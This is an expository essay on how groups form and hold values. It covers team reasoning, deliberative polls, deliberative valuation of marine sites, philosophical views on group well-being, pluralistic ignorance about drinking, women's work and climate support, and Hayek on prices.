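Sugden and Bacharach's solution is for each player to ask "What should we do?" Ana compares all four combinations, sees that High and High is best for the pair, and chooses High. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes both economists' definitions. For Bacharach, a team reasoner works out which combination of everyone's actions would be best for the team, then does her part in it. Sugden adds that a team exists to the extent that people see themselves as belonging to it, which involves beliefs about whether the others reason this way too. These beliefs matter because Ana gets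 nothing from choosing High if Ben chooses Low.

People who choose High aren't necessarily team reasoning. A player who assumes the other will choose at random should also choose High, because High then has an expected payoff of 1, compared with ½ for Low.

Team reasoning also needs some standard for what is best for the team. This is easy in Hi-Lo because both players always get the same payoff. If Ana and Ben wanted different things, they would have to decide how to combine their interests, perhaps by adding up their payoffs. The theory explains how members can act on an aggregate, but they still need an aggregate to act on. It also doesn't give members the standing to rebuke one another that Gilbert describes. If Ben carelessly chooses Low, Ana may be annoyed, but he hasn't broken any promise to her.

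### Deliberative polls

Most groups can talk before they decide. The political theorist Jon Elster described the hope that rational discussion would make people's preferences unanimous and so remove the need for an aggregation rule. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) call this hope unrealistic and test whether discussion helps people see their disagreement in the same terms.

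Suppose a town must choose between coal, gas and wind power. Coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. People who see the choice this way may put any of the three first, but they won't put gas last. A group's preferences are single-peaked when the options can be put in one order so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. Majority preferences then can't form a cycle. List and colleagues measured how close each group came to having single-peaked preferences by finding the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same order.

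The data came from nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia, covering thirteen issues. In each poll, researchers interviewed a random sample and sent them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spent a weekend discussing the issues in randomly assigned small groups and questioning experts, after which they answered the same questions again.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in the share fitting one order |
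|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14.1 percentage points |
| Moderate | 3 | +11.6 percentage points |
| High | 3 | −0.6 percentage points |

The biggest change was in New Haven, Connecticut, where participants discussed whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The proportion of participants whose rankings fitted one order rose from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent. It did not increase overall on some issues, including the future of the British monarchy and Australia's referendum on becoming a republic, which people had presumably been arguing about for some time.

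Discussion increased agreement on first choices for only four of the thirteen issues. In one Texas poll about electricity, 112 of the 156 people with a recorded first choice initially favoured energy conservation. After a weekend of discussion, 79 of 225 did, and many more people wanted new coal or gas plants. Yet the share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options rose from 37 to 50 per cent.

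On the ten issues for which List and colleagues had test scores, the share fitting one order rose by an average of 14.7 points among participants who knew the most at the end, and by 5.2 points among the others. This suggests that people were learning, not just copying politicians they liked, although the better-informed participants may have differed in other ways. In New Haven, half the participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the local airport first. In both halves, most or all of the change on taxes came while they were discussing taxes, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it.

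These results are encouraging for majority rule, but they make it harder to say what a group values. On eight of the thirteen issues, the option that beat all the others in pairwise votes was different after the weekend. The people and the rule were the same, so anyone reporting the group's preference has to choose between the rankings from before and after the discussion.

### What divers and anglers would pay

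Deliberation can also change how much people say something is worth. Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making*, asked British divers and sea anglers about donations to protect hypothetical marine sites. An online survey reached 1,683 people, and 130 people attended four-hour workshops. Of the 95 who did both, Kenter and colleagues excluded 43 for giving protest answers, such as refusing to pay because they thought the money should come from taxes. The other 52 each valued four sites at each of five stages:

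| Stage | Question | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Online survey | What would you give? | £8.86 |
| 2. After discussing information about marine life | What would you give? | £9.22 |
| 3. In a group | What is a fair amount to ask of divers and anglers? | £5.72 |
| 4. After sharing stories and discussing values | What would you give? | £7.28 |
| 5. In a group | What is a fair amount to ask of divers and anglers? | £4.30 |

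Before stage 4, participants told one another about memorable experiences at sea. They also picked their five most important values from a list that included freedom, social justice and protecting the environment. In the group stages they discussed each site and voted if they couldn't agree. One angler told the others, "You've talked me up to £20 but I'm not going up to £40!"

The final figure is 51 per cent below the first. Kenter and colleagues don't think participants had come to care less about the sea. In the discussions, people pointed out that they could spend each pound only once, and that it was unfair to ask for a lot of money for a site that some of them couldn't use. The group figures also better matched what people had said in the survey about how much such places contributed to their well-being. Most participants felt more confident about their workshop answers.

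However, participants answered a different question in the group stages. Someone can be willing to give £9 and also think that £5 is a fair amount to ask of everyone, without having changed their mind. So the low figures at stages 3 and 5 don't show that group discussion reduced the value people placed on the sites. Stages 1, 2 and 4 are easier to compare because the question stayed the same. Answers changed little after the information session and were 18 per cent below the survey figure by stage 4. Even this drop is hard to interpret, because by then participants had taken part in a group valuation and were looking at a new set of sites.

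*Integrating deliberative monetary valuation, systems modelling and participatory mapping* (Kenter, 2016) found a similar pattern on the Scottish coast. After deliberation, people's individual answers fell between their original answers and the group's. The "fair price" question and the discussions moved participants towards thinking like policymakers, so this study doesn't separate their effects either.

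Another approach is to let the group agree on how much society as a whole should pay. In *Deliberative Democratic Monetary Valuation to implement the Ecosystem Approach*, Orchard-Webb and colleagues (2016) had a single group deliberate on this over three workshops.

Valuing Nature's *Demystifying shared and social values* (2019) concludes from research of this kind that the values people state as individuals are only some of the values they hold, and that deliberation is often necessary to reveal the rest. The marine study is compatible with this, but also with people having formed some of their values during the workshops. To tell which happened, we would need to know what participants valued before anyone asked them to think about it.

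### Aggregates of revised values

After a deliberative poll, each participant still has their own ranking, and the group still needs a rule for combining these rankings. The result is therefore an aggregate of revised values. How it relates to the original values depends on how people revised them, as the three residents' ratings show.

Suppose the residents are so impressed by one another's views that each adopts the average of all three sets of ratings. Everyone now rates the park at 5, the library at about 4.7 and the clinic at 4. The library used to win a majority vote, but now the park wins unanimously. The totals are still 15, 14 and 12, so a committee that adds up ratings would choose the park both before and after the change.

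Now suppose that Ana is stubborn and persuasive. She keeps her ratings, while Ben and Chloe each move halfway towards hers.

| | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 12 |

The committee would get the same totals by giving Ana's original ratings a weight of 2 and the others' a weight of ½ each. The discussion has therefore given Ana four times as much weight as Ben or Chloe, even though the committee may believe it is counting everyone equally. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, discusses claims that some participants dominate small groups in a similar way, and that discussion makes attitudes more uniform or more extreme.

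People sometimes revise their values because of new information, rather than by moving towards one another's values. Someone who learns that wind power is more expensive than she thought may change her ranking, whatever the others prefer. No formula applied to the original ratings could then predict the new total. The group's values would be an aggregate of its members' values after deliberation, but not of their values before it.

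A joint commitment, by contrast, continues to bind the residents even if they all later change their ratings. It can also hinder deliberation, because members can learn from one another only if they say what they think, and anyone who speaks against a value the group has committed to risks a rebuke. A group that wants its official values to keep up with its members' opinions therefore has to let them express doubts without breaking the commitment.

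## Can something be good for a group apart from its members' good?

A family can discuss a move to another city, agree on it unanimously and end up worse off. So even a full account of what a group prefers doesn't tell us what is good for it. Economists usually assume that a society's welfare is some function of its members' welfare. Wiland thinks they need an argument for this, because a whole can lack a property that all its parts have. Every member of a group might be doing well while the group itself is not. He sets out four positions:

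- Eliminativism: groups exist, but nothing is good or bad for them. "The crowd had a bad morning" is just a quick way of saying that the people in it did.
- The reductive view: a group's well-being is a function of its members' well-being and nothing else.
- Partialism: a group's well-being depends partly on its members' well-being and partly on something else, such as success in its mission. Two charities could then be equally well off, although one has happier staff and the other achieves more of its aims.
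- The independent view: a group's well-being doesn't depend on its members' well-being at all.

The independent view allows for causal links between a group's good and its members' good. A plague that sickens the workers at Wiland's widget firm also harms the firm, because sick people make fewer widgets. But if output stayed high while everyone was miserable, the firm would be no worse off. Wiland finds this view plausible for profit-making corporations, and he suspects that different positions are right for different kinds of group.

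The philosopher L. W. Sumner, whom Wiland quotes, holds a view between eliminativism and the reductive view. He thinks talk of a group's welfare is either a metaphor or a way of referring to its members' welfare taken together. He writes, "Collectivities have no interests to be promoted beyond those of individuals".

### Totals, averages and George

Anyone who accepts the reductive view has to say which function of members' well-being determines the group's. Wiland reports that the philosopher Ben Bradley tested the obvious candidates. Adding up members' well-being favours large groups too much. If a billion people each have a well-being of 100, and 200 billion others each have a well-being of 1, the larger group has twice the total, but it hardly seems better off.

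Averaging avoids this problem but creates another. Bradley compares 100 moderately well-off people with a group of 99 unhappy people and George, who is extraordinarily well off. With some illustrative numbers, the groups look like this:

| | Total | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 99 people at 10 and George at 5,000 | 5,990 | 59.9 | 10 |

George's group has the higher average, even though everyone else in it is worse off than everyone in the other group. It also has the higher total, since the groups are the same size. The median gives a more sensible answer here, but Bradley rejects it. If 51 members of a group of 100 have a well-being level of 50, the median is 50 whether the other 49 are in misery or in bliss. He concludes that the average is the most plausible of the options he considers.

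Wiland takes these difficulties as a reason to look beyond the reductive view, which seems premature. Suppose we average the square roots of people's well-being, a function someone might adopt anyway out of fairness to the worse off. George's group then scores about 3.8 and the other group about 7.1, while the billion happy people score 10 and the 200 billion score 1. This function gets both cases right and uses only members' well-being. Bradley's cases therefore count only against particular functions and leave open whether some other function is correct.

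His cases also concern populations, which have no mission that could succeed or fail. If a group's well-being ever depends on something besides its members' well-being, we should expect this of a union or an orchestra, not of a collection of people who may have nothing to do with one another.

### Does a group's success benefit its members?

Wiland also considers whether a member can be better off simply because the group is. Most apparent examples have another explanation. If a toxic administrator leaves Pat's department, Pat may benefit because she cares about the department. But if she cared deeply about whether scientists count Pluto as a planet, their decision could benefit her in the same way. In both cases, she is better off because she gets what she wants, not because she belongs to the department.

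To isolate the effect of membership, Wiland imagines a cross-country race between Arkansas and Brigham Young University in which only the times of each team's fastest five runners count. Arkansas wins, and the two teams' sixth runners finish in the same time. Brigham Young's sixth runner comes from Arkansas and has always supported the Arkansas team, so the two women want the same things and are equally pleased with the result. Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner is nevertheless better off, because her team is.

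He admits that others may react differently. A critic could also deny that the two women's achievements are the same, since one has won a national championship as part of a team and the other has lost one. The Arkansas runner would then be better off because of something she has done, and we wouldn't need to mention her team's well-being to explain why.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects more generally that my welfare must not be alien to me, and so must not depend on what other people or groups are like. Wiland replies that a group I belong to is not alien to me, because "we" is a first-person pronoun just as "I" is. This sounds right for a close family, but less so for a group such as everyone born in March.

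There is also a threat of circularity if your success benefits your department and your department's success benefits you. Wiland uses deliberately artificial numbers to show that a single discovery need not then make you both infinitely well off. Suppose a discovery raises your well-being from 50 to 60. A tenth of your department's well-being depends on yours, so your gain of 20 per cent raises the department's by 2 per cent, from 500 to 510. A tenth of your well-being depends on the department's, so you gain a further 0.2 per cent and reach about 60.1. The department then gains another 0.02 per cent, and so on, with each round of gains a hundredth of the size of the one before.

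Wiland's calculation leaves out your four colleagues, who also gain when the department does. If we include them, each round of benefits is a twentieth the size of the one before, and the department ends up at about 510.5. The benefits would pass back and forth without shrinking only if the department depended entirely on its members and they depended entirely on it.

Downward dependence is compatible with the reductive view. Suppose a group's well-being is the average of its members' well-being, while each member's well-being depends 90 per cent on how their own life is going and 10 per cent on the group's well-being. If three members' own lives are at 80, 50 and 20, their well-being is 77, 50 and 23, and the group's is 50, which is also the average of 80, 50 and 20. The group's good affects each member's good, but the group's good is still determined by how the members' own lives are going.

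Wiland expects a group's good and its members' good to depend on each other mainly in what he calls mirror groups, such as families, schools and unions. These groups exist to look after their members, and their members tend to identify with them. He thinks this makes better sense of the old union motto that an injury to one is an injury to all.

### Moore's organic unities

The English philosopher G. E. Moore gave a different reason to doubt that a group's value is a sum. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that a whole's value "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts".

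Moore's example is someone's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought this awareness has great value, while the same object has little or none if nobody is aware of it. The great value must belong to the combination, because consciousness of a dull object can have very little value even when nothing is wrong with the object. If the object and consciousness are each worth 1 alone and the whole is worth 50, the other 48 belong to neither part.

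Moore called wholes like this organic. He insisted that the parts have the same value inside the whole as outside it. Two stones make a pair although neither is a pair by itself, and a valuable whole can likewise consist of parts that have no value of their own.

Moore's principle could apply to groups as well as to experiences. Someone might think that a society of varied lives is better than a society of near-identical ones, even if everyone in both is equally well off, so that neither is fairer than the other. This view conflicts with Harsanyi's unanimity premise if we apply that premise to well-being, because two outcomes that are equally good for every member would differ in overall value.

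McTaggart (1908), in *The Individualism of Value*, accepted Moore's principle within a single mind, where two features of one person's experience may be worth more together than apart, but not across several minds. He held that only conscious beings and their states have value for their own sake, and that two people don't add up to a third conscious being. When we call one town more drunken than another, he said, we mean that its inhabitants drink more in total or on average, since no town can get drunk. He thought the value of a group is likewise just the sum of the separate values in it.

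Love looks like a counterexample, because it seems to be a good that two people have between them. McTaggart answered that when two people love each other, there is one relation but two goods, each person's state of loving the other. The relation can't be a state of only one of them, because it connects both, and two people can't have numerically the same state. He concluded that society is only a means to individuals' good, and that worshipping the state is as reasonable as worshipping a sewage pipe, which is also very useful.

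This argument depends on the premise that only conscious beings and their states have value, which McTaggart said he couldn't prove. Moore had asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other a single heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world exist. McTaggart was certain that beauty nobody ever knows about has no value, but he admitted that neither of them had an argument.

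Even if only conscious states have value of their own, it doesn't follow that a group's good is the sum of the values of its members' states. How much each state adds might depend on what other states there are. For example, the thousandth copy of the same happy life might add less than the first.

Moore's principle also leaves open whether anything is good *for* a group, because it is about how good a whole is. A painting, for example, can be very good without having any interests. An eliminativist about group well-being can therefore accept all of Moore's argument.

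### A dam and a language

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some goods are irreducibly social. Kaszynska describes his contrast between a dam and a culture in *Cultural value and economic value in arts and culture*. Nobody can build a dam to protect one house in a valley without protecting the neighbours, so economists count it as a public good. The dam's value still breaks down into benefits for individuals, a dry house for each family, but Taylor thinks the value of a culture doesn't break down like this.

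*Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba 2010) reconstructs Taylor's argument, which starts with language. A sentence has meaning only within a system of words and rules, and that system is more than a collection of the sentences people have spoken. Taylor thinks actions are similar, because nobody can set out to be a good socialist or a witty guest without a culture in which those descriptions make sense. If we value people's ability to choose and act, we must therefore value the culture that makes it possible.

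Taylor distinguishes a culture from an ordinary tool. Neolithic villagers had too few workers to build pyramids, but we can imagine some way around that. We can't imagine how people could have thoughts that make sense only within a particular culture without that culture. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, quotes Taylor's conclusion that cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

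Some smaller goods are social in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes the legal philosopher Denise Réaume's idea of a participatory good, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy it too. A convivial party is an example, because it isn't much good to a guest if no one else is enjoying it, whereas clean air is good for me whether or not it is good for you.

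The usual reply is that these goods matter only because of the people whose lives they improve. Michael Hartney calls this position value-individualism in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991). He distinguishes it from the view that shared goods are valuable only as instruments. A friendship, for instance, can be part of what makes someone's life good, not just a way of getting something else. A value-individualist can therefore agree with Taylor that a culture is more than an instrument, and still say that it matters only because it is part of people's lives.

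The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, objects to Taylor that anything valuable must at some point be valuable to someone. Keba answers that Taylor never denied this. Taylor claims that some goods are good for us together, and that we can't understand their value by studying each person in isolation, but he doesn't treat the group as an additional beneficiary.

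Keba objects to Taylor's step from needing a culture to valuing it for its own sake. Cultures have preconditions too. The idea of death as a merciful release makes sense only because people die, often after a painful illness. If we must value whatever our thoughts and choices presuppose, we should also value mortality and illness, which few people would want to foster for their own sake. This objection seems right. Taylor may have shown that cultures are indispensable, but he needs a further reason to say they are good in themselves.

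His argument is also weaker against weighted sums than it first appears. It rules out valuing a language by asking what each speaker would gain from it if nobody else spoke it. But a weighted sum adds utilities for whole outcomes, not for separate possessions. Ana can give 10 points to a town where everyone speaks Welsh and none to a town where only she does. Ben and Chloe can do the same, and a committee can still add up their ratings.

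### When the group flourishes and its members don't

A note in Hartney's paper discusses a case from the philosopher Michael McDonald. The children of a linguistic minority might do better in life if they gave up their mother tongue, although the language might then die out in the area or even the world. McDonald suggests that teaching the children in their mother tongue may benefit the linguistic community and not the children. Hartney asks whether this means that the community has an interest beyond the interests of all its members, or only that what is best for these children is bad for other speakers, which nobody disputes.

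If every speaker of a language and all their descendants would be better off without it, and nobody else would miss it, value-individualists must say that its disappearance is no loss. They can soften this by pointing out, as Hartney does, that a group can end because its members leave or because they die, and that these are morally very different. But anyone who thinks the death of a language is bad in itself will find the conclusion hard to accept.

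In practice, value-individualists can often justify protecting a group. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, accepts that only individuals matter ultimately, but includes people who don't exist yet. When women in some countries changed the roles open to them at home and at work in the twentieth century, they also changed the lives of people whom nobody could have identified at the time. Lyon argues that it can therefore make sense to ask how a policy affects women as a group, as well as each woman now alive. But this argument gives no reason to keep a language that would make all its future speakers worse off.

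The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović takes the opposite view, which he calls value-collectivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he holds that groups can have a value that is independent of what they contribute to their members' well-being. This gives him a reason to save the language, but that reason can prevail even when saving it leaves everyone worse off. Suppose the language's survival counts for 10 points in itself, and keeping it makes each of three speakers 3 points worse off. The total then favours keeping it, by 10 to 9. A value-collectivist could avoid this result by counting the group's own value only when the options are equally good for the members, but then it would rarely affect a decision.

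People can accept Wiland's independent view without holding that a group's good matters in itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's example, dropping an out-of-form player is good for a football club that aims to win matches, even if he badly wants to play. But oil is also good for an engine, and an engine's good doesn't matter in itself. So we can say that a firm is flourishing while its workers are miserable, and deny that its flourishing gives anyone a reason to put up with the misery. This is true even if the firm is an agent with its own goals, since having goals doesn't by itself make it important to fulfil them.

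On the reductive view, whether a group can do well while its members do badly depends on the function that combines their well-being into the group's. If the function is an average, the group's well-being can't be high when every member's is low, but it can be high when nearly every member's is low, as in George's group. Partialists allow more of these cases, since they hold that success in a mission can make up for some unhappiness among the members.

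If members' good also depends on their group's good, the workers in a flourishing firm are slightly better off than their own lives suggest, even if they care nothing for the firm. Their employer could then cite the firm's success as a benefit to them. This implication is less objectionable if, as Wiland suggests, dependence runs in both directions mainly in mirror groups, because a firm that leaves its workers miserable is not looking after them and so is probably not a mirror group.

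## How well do members know what their group values?

The committee of three residents can add up ratings because all three have supplied them. Most groups never collect ratings, so their members have to guess what the others value. This often leads to pluralistic ignorance, in which many members make the same mistake about the others' values. In the most extreme cases, most members hold an opinion that most of them believe is unpopular.

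### Drinking, segregation, women's work and the climate

Prentice and Miller (1993) asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus. In one survey, 132 students rated themselves and the average student on an eleven-point scale. In another, 242 students also rated their friends, and some rated others before themselves. In both surveys, students rated themselves as less comfortable than they thought others were. If they had judged one another correctly, the average ratings for themselves and for others would have been about the same. A survey of 94 students about a campus ban on beer kegs gave a similar result. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that reconstructs classic experiments to test whether AI agents can simulate the participants, the misperception was associated with less willingness to act and more alienation.

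O'Gorman (1975), cited in *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), found that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

Their own study concerns Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. The average man knew 15 of the others in his group. Each man stated anonymously whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. 87 per cent agreed, but the average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low. In a national survey of about 1,500 young married men, 82 per cent agreed and 92 per cent guessed too low.

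The largest study is the Global Climate Change Survey, which Andre and colleagues (2024) conducted in 125 countries. Interviewers spoke to 129,902 randomly selected people by telephone or in person, according to *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024). They asked whether people would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and what share of others in their country they thought would. Our World in Data reports that 69 per cent said they would, while the average guess was 43 per cent. People guessed too low in every country.

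Some of these errors are more serious than others. Half the men in Riyadh guessed 67 per cent or more, so most of them knew that they were in the majority and were wrong only about its size. The worldwide guess about climate change, by contrast, put a majority below half. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman and colleagues, 2022) found the same error in a survey of 6,119 Americans. Between 66 and 80 per cent of Americans supported major climate policies, but nearly everyone thought that only a minority did.

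### Telling the men the true figure

Bursztyn and colleagues showed a random half of the Riyadh men how many people in their session had agreed. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23.5% | 32.0% |
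| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in employment. However, the later figures rely on what husbands said about their wives, and about a quarter of the original men are missing from them.

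Among men who had not overestimated support, sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 per cent. Among those who had overestimated it, the information made no clear difference. We would expect this pattern if fear of disapproval had been holding men back, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The effect was just as large when Bursztyn and colleagues counted only men who had supported women's work from the start. So the information seems to have changed what these men expected others to think of them rather than their own views.

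Even the men who had seen that nearly nine in ten men in the room held the view later guessed that only 57 per cent of their neighbours did, so they evidently didn't conclude that the rest of the neighbourhood agreed as widely.

In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Of those who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18 per cent chose the malls. Telling women that 82 per cent of young married men approved of women working outside the home raised that share by 15 percentage points.

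*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicates the underestimation among male and female students at King Saud University, but finds markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. Someone may think that women should be allowed to work and also worry about the effect on their families. The 87 per cent figure therefore measures support for allowing women to work, and men's other values may still weigh against women actually doing so.

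### How people come to misjudge each other

People can't observe each other's private attitudes, so they infer them from behaviour. In the Saudi national survey, only 4 per cent of the men had a wife who worked outside the home. A man who judged his neighbours' opinions by counting working wives would conclude that hardly anyone approved of women working. But his neighbours may be keeping their wives at home because they have made the same inference about him.

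Conversation could correct the mistake, but many men told Bursztyn and colleagues that they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Misperceptions were very small among men who often discussed it and very large among those who rarely did.

People also misstate their preferences in public because of how others may react, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. His examples include the late Soviet Union, where many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it. Someone who praises a government they dislike gives others false evidence about public opinion, rather than just withholding evidence as a silent person would, and this may persuade others to praise it too.

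Suppose 80 of a club's 100 members privately want to admit women, but each will say so only if they think at least half the club agrees. The other 20 openly oppose the idea. Members hear 20 voices against and none in favour, so the 80 assume they are a small minority and stay silent. If the club then publishes the result of a secret ballot, all 80 can speak up. The ballot changes what members say in public without changing their private values. *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2025) presents a mathematical model based on a similar principle. People in the model see only the opinions that others express, so they can misread the norm and hide their own views, even though hiding them causes psychological strain.

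Katz and Allport studied this kind of conformity as early as 1931, when they surveyed white fraternity members about admitting Black students. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) cite that study as a case of people following an opinion they wrongly took to be the norm. They also explain how people can misjudge the norm even when no one hides their views. If news media often report discrimination but rarely report how many people support diversity, audiences will conclude that most Americans don't care about it.

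Stereotypes can have a similar effect. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived*, studied nationally representative samples from 60 countries. In the less gender-equal countries, people underestimated support for women's basic rights and for affirmative action, especially support among men. In the more equal countries, people underestimated support for basic rights but overestimated support for affirmative action, especially support among women. Preference falsification could explain errors in both directions, since people may hide opposition as well as support. But the differences between guesses about men and about women suggest that people also rely on stereotypes of what each sex wants.

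### Is the "true" figure true?

All these studies measure a group's real opinion by asking its members. If people exaggerate their support for views that sound respectable, their guesses about others may be more accurate than their answers about themselves. In *Misperceptions About Others*, a review of 81 papers, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) accept that this is possible where stigma is strong.

Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in Saudi Arabia to test whether men were hiding their real opinions in the survey. Some men saw a list of controversial policies and reported how many they supported, but not which ones. Others saw the same list with one addition, that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share who supported the addition, without any individual revealing his opinion. The estimate was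 80 per cent, very close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly. The researchers also checked whether men expected others to lie in the survey. Guesses about other men's true opinions were almost the same as guesses about their answers.

The climate figures are less secure. In 2026, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues published a partial replication, *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*. They asked 1,034 Germans online whether they would give 1 per cent of their income, and how many people out of 100 would. The average guess was 14 percentage points below the share who said yes, but 41 points below the share who had said yes in Andre and colleagues' German telephone interviews. About two-thirds of the larger gap therefore depends on which survey we use to measure actual willingness. People may have exaggerated on the telephone, but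 the results could also differ because those interviews took place in 2021 and 2022 or because the samples differ. Germans' misperception may therefore be much smaller than the original survey suggests, though it doesn't disappear.

### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Another doubt is that people who are unsure of a percentage tend to avoid extreme answers, so they guess too low when the true share is large and too high when it is small. Tiede, Maur and Betsch tested this in five experiments with 5,081 participants in Germany and the United States (*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, *Nature Climate Change*, July 2026).

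In one experiment, they asked people whether they would donate 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports the results:

| | True share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Said they were willing to donate | 37% | 34% |
| Actually donated | 4% | 23% |

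Participants slightly underestimated how many people would say yes and greatly overestimated how many would pay. In another experiment, they underestimated support for popular climate policies and overestimated support for unpopular ones. A tendency to think others don't care about the climate would not produce both errors.

A drift towards the middle could explain why people worldwide guessed 43 per cent when the truth was 69, even though 43 is on the far side of 50, because people need not drift towards exactly 50. Suppose each guess is one-third of the true share plus two-thirds of 32.5, the figure people would give if they knew nothing. This formula fits both rows of the table, which proves little because some straight line will fit any two points. But it also turns 69 per cent into about 45, which is close to the worldwide guess. It does worse for the men in Riyadh, giving 51 per cent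 when they guessed 63, perhaps because they knew half the people in the room.

Bursztyn and Yang's review gives some evidence that drift doesn't explain all of the errors. If it did, people should be most accurate when the true share is near the middle of the scale, and they found no sign of this. Errors were also lopsided in about nine-tenths of cases, wherever the truth lay. For instance, three times as many Europeans overestimate the number of immigrants as underestimate it. But the review compares studies on very different subjects, while Tiede and colleagues compared common and rare behaviour within the same subject. Drift probably explains much of the climate gap, but less of the errors about women's work, which were largest among men who avoided the topic. Drift may still contribute to those errors, because people who know less may also drift more.

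A mistake about what the group values can affect behaviour whatever caused it. A man who underestimates his neighbours' support because he is bad at estimating percentages has the same reason to fear their disapproval as one whose neighbours have misled him.

### When the truth makes little difference

Recent attempts to correct people's beliefs about climate opinion have mostly had weak effects. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* describes a study of 3,653 people in eleven countries, who underestimated how many others shared the majority's views by between 7.5 per cent in Indonesia and 20.8 per cent in Brazil. Telling them the true figure had little effect, though it may have made them slightly more willing to say what they thought. Tiede and colleagues told some participants that 68 per cent of people were willing to donate. More of them then said they were willing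 too, but donations didn't clearly change. Bursztyn and Yang likewise found that large changes in behaviour often appear only in studies that measure it immediately.

The Saudi results are therefore unusual in lasting for months. One likely reason is that neighbours can see whether a woman goes out to work, whereas nobody sees a donation in an online survey. Correcting a misperception should help most when fear of other people's reactions is the main obstacle. It is unlikely to help much when someone stays at home because of the cost, or doubts that the charity will spend the money well. Madalina Vlasceanu of Stanford University, who was not involved in the German and American experiments, makes a related point to Milligan, that visible acts such as protesting may influence other people more than private acts such as donating.

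### A majority that believes it is a minority

Most members of a group can hold a value that most members think is unpopular. The 80 club members' own attitudes determine whether they want to admit women, but their views about what the club wants depend on their beliefs about one another, which can all be false at once. The club's members have an aggregate attitude but no common one, like the philosophers who kept quiet about eating meat.

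The club's decision then depends on how it collects opinions. Under majority rule, a secret ballot would admit women by 80 votes to 20. In a show of hands, the 80 might vote against their own wishes, and the club would keep women out by 100 votes to none. An aggregation rule can only combine the preferences members report, and members who are frightened report false ones.

The problem is worse when officials act on their own impression of what people want. Sevincer and colleagues also surveyed 1,599 German politicians, some of whom may have passed the questionnaire to their staff. The respondents underestimated the public's willingness to give 1 per cent of income by 29 points compared with the online sample, about twice the public's own error. Respondents from every party also greatly underestimated public acceptance of climate taxes and laws. A government that sincerely tried to follow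 its citizens' values could therefore reject a policy that most of them would accept.

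## Can a group follow a value that no member has worked out?

Suppose the three residents write down their ratings and put them in a box. An accountant adds up the ratings and announces that the park has won. Everyone now knows the result, although no resident has seen another's ratings. If the accountant doesn't explain his method, the residents don't know the aggregation rule either, and may wrongly assume that he took medians. Or the residents might know every rating and agree to add them up, but never do so.

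People can be ignorant of the members' values, the rule that combines them, or the result, even if they know the other two. Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about the members' values. Buyers in a market and ants in a colony usually know none of the three, but their actions still depend on what the others want or have found out.

### Hayek on prices

An economist who knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources could in principle calculate the best use of those resources. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that society faces a different problem, because nobody ever has all that information. Much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of short-lived opportunities. Central planners can't get such facts from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together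 goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter a great deal to someone on the spot.

Hayek thought that prices deal with this problem, and his example is tin. Somebody finds a profitable new use for it, or a source of supply disappears. Either way, the price rises and people use less. Demand then rises for substitutes, and for substitutes for those substitutes. Hardly any of the people who adjust know which of the two causes was responsible, and they don't need to. Hayek called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people could economise on a material without anyone giving an order, and with perhaps only a handful knowing the reason.

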